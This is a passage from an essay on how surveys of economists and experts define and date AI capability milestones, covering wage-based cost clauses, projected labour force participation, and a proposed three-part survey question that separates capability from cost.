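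The summary describes the scenarios only in terms of what AI can do, but under the questionnaire's cost clause, a capability counts as achieved only if the computing costs no more than the salary of a suitable professional in 2025. This is a fixed-wage reading at current compute prices, except that the computing can cost as much as the salary rather than less. The institute's expert panel allows a cost of up to five times current pay. If a clerk earned $30 an hour in 2025 and later earns $18, the limit is $30 in the economists' survey and $90 under the panel's definition.

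The fixed year is useful because the survey also asks what would happen to employment in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall to AI. If the scenario had required machines to be cheaper than people at market wages, a collapse in pay could have made people cheaper again and ended the scenario whose effects the economists were forecasting.

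The cost clause works less well in how it limits the AI's cost, which it sets at the salary of a professional who spends "the same amount of time" on the task. Suppose a person who earns $60 an hour needs ten hours to write a report, while an AI needs six minutes. The person's report costs $600, but the limit for the AI, taken literally, is six minutes' pay, or $6. An AI that wrote the report for $50 would fail the test despite saving the employer $550. Basing the limit on what the person would earn for the finished report avoids this problem.

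Better definitions won't settle most of the argument about AI's economic effects. In the full working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Forecasters could agree on the date of a milestone and still disagree about how many people would have jobs afterwards.

### A question that names its wage and compute price

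A survey can ask the same people about capability and cost separately, and say which prices to use. For example:

> These questions cover every task that people in the United States did for pay in 2025, except tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Machines count even if nobody uses them. **(A)** When will machines first be able to do every one of these tasks without human help, at least as well as a typical worker did in 2025, whatever it costs? **(B)** When will machines first be able to do all of this for less than a typical worker earned for the same task in 2025, at average 2025 US prices for compute, energy and equipment? **(C)** When will machines first be able to do all of this for less than the lowest wage that would attract enough people to do each task at that time, given the prices of compute, energy and equipment at that time and ignoring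 minimum-wage laws? For each part, what is the chance that it ever happens, and by what year do you think it is 50% likely to have happened, if it happens at all?

Part A is a capability milestone that B and C both require, so nobody should give B or C a higher probability than A by any date. Researchers could use this to find respondents who have misread the question. Forecasting C also requires forecasting wages and compute prices, which forecasting B does not. A large gap between someone's answers to B and C therefore shows how much they expect wages and compute prices to matter.

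B fixes the price of compute, so better chips don't count toward meeting it. A survey could count them by fixing the prices of materials and electricity instead.

Respondents may still imagine a different wage from the one in the question. AI Impacts already tests its surveys by having people think aloud as they answer, so it could ask them which year's pay they have in mind. C is the better question for forecasters who mainly want to know whether people will still be able to compete for work, since the answer to B could be 2040 even if most people still had jobs in 2060.
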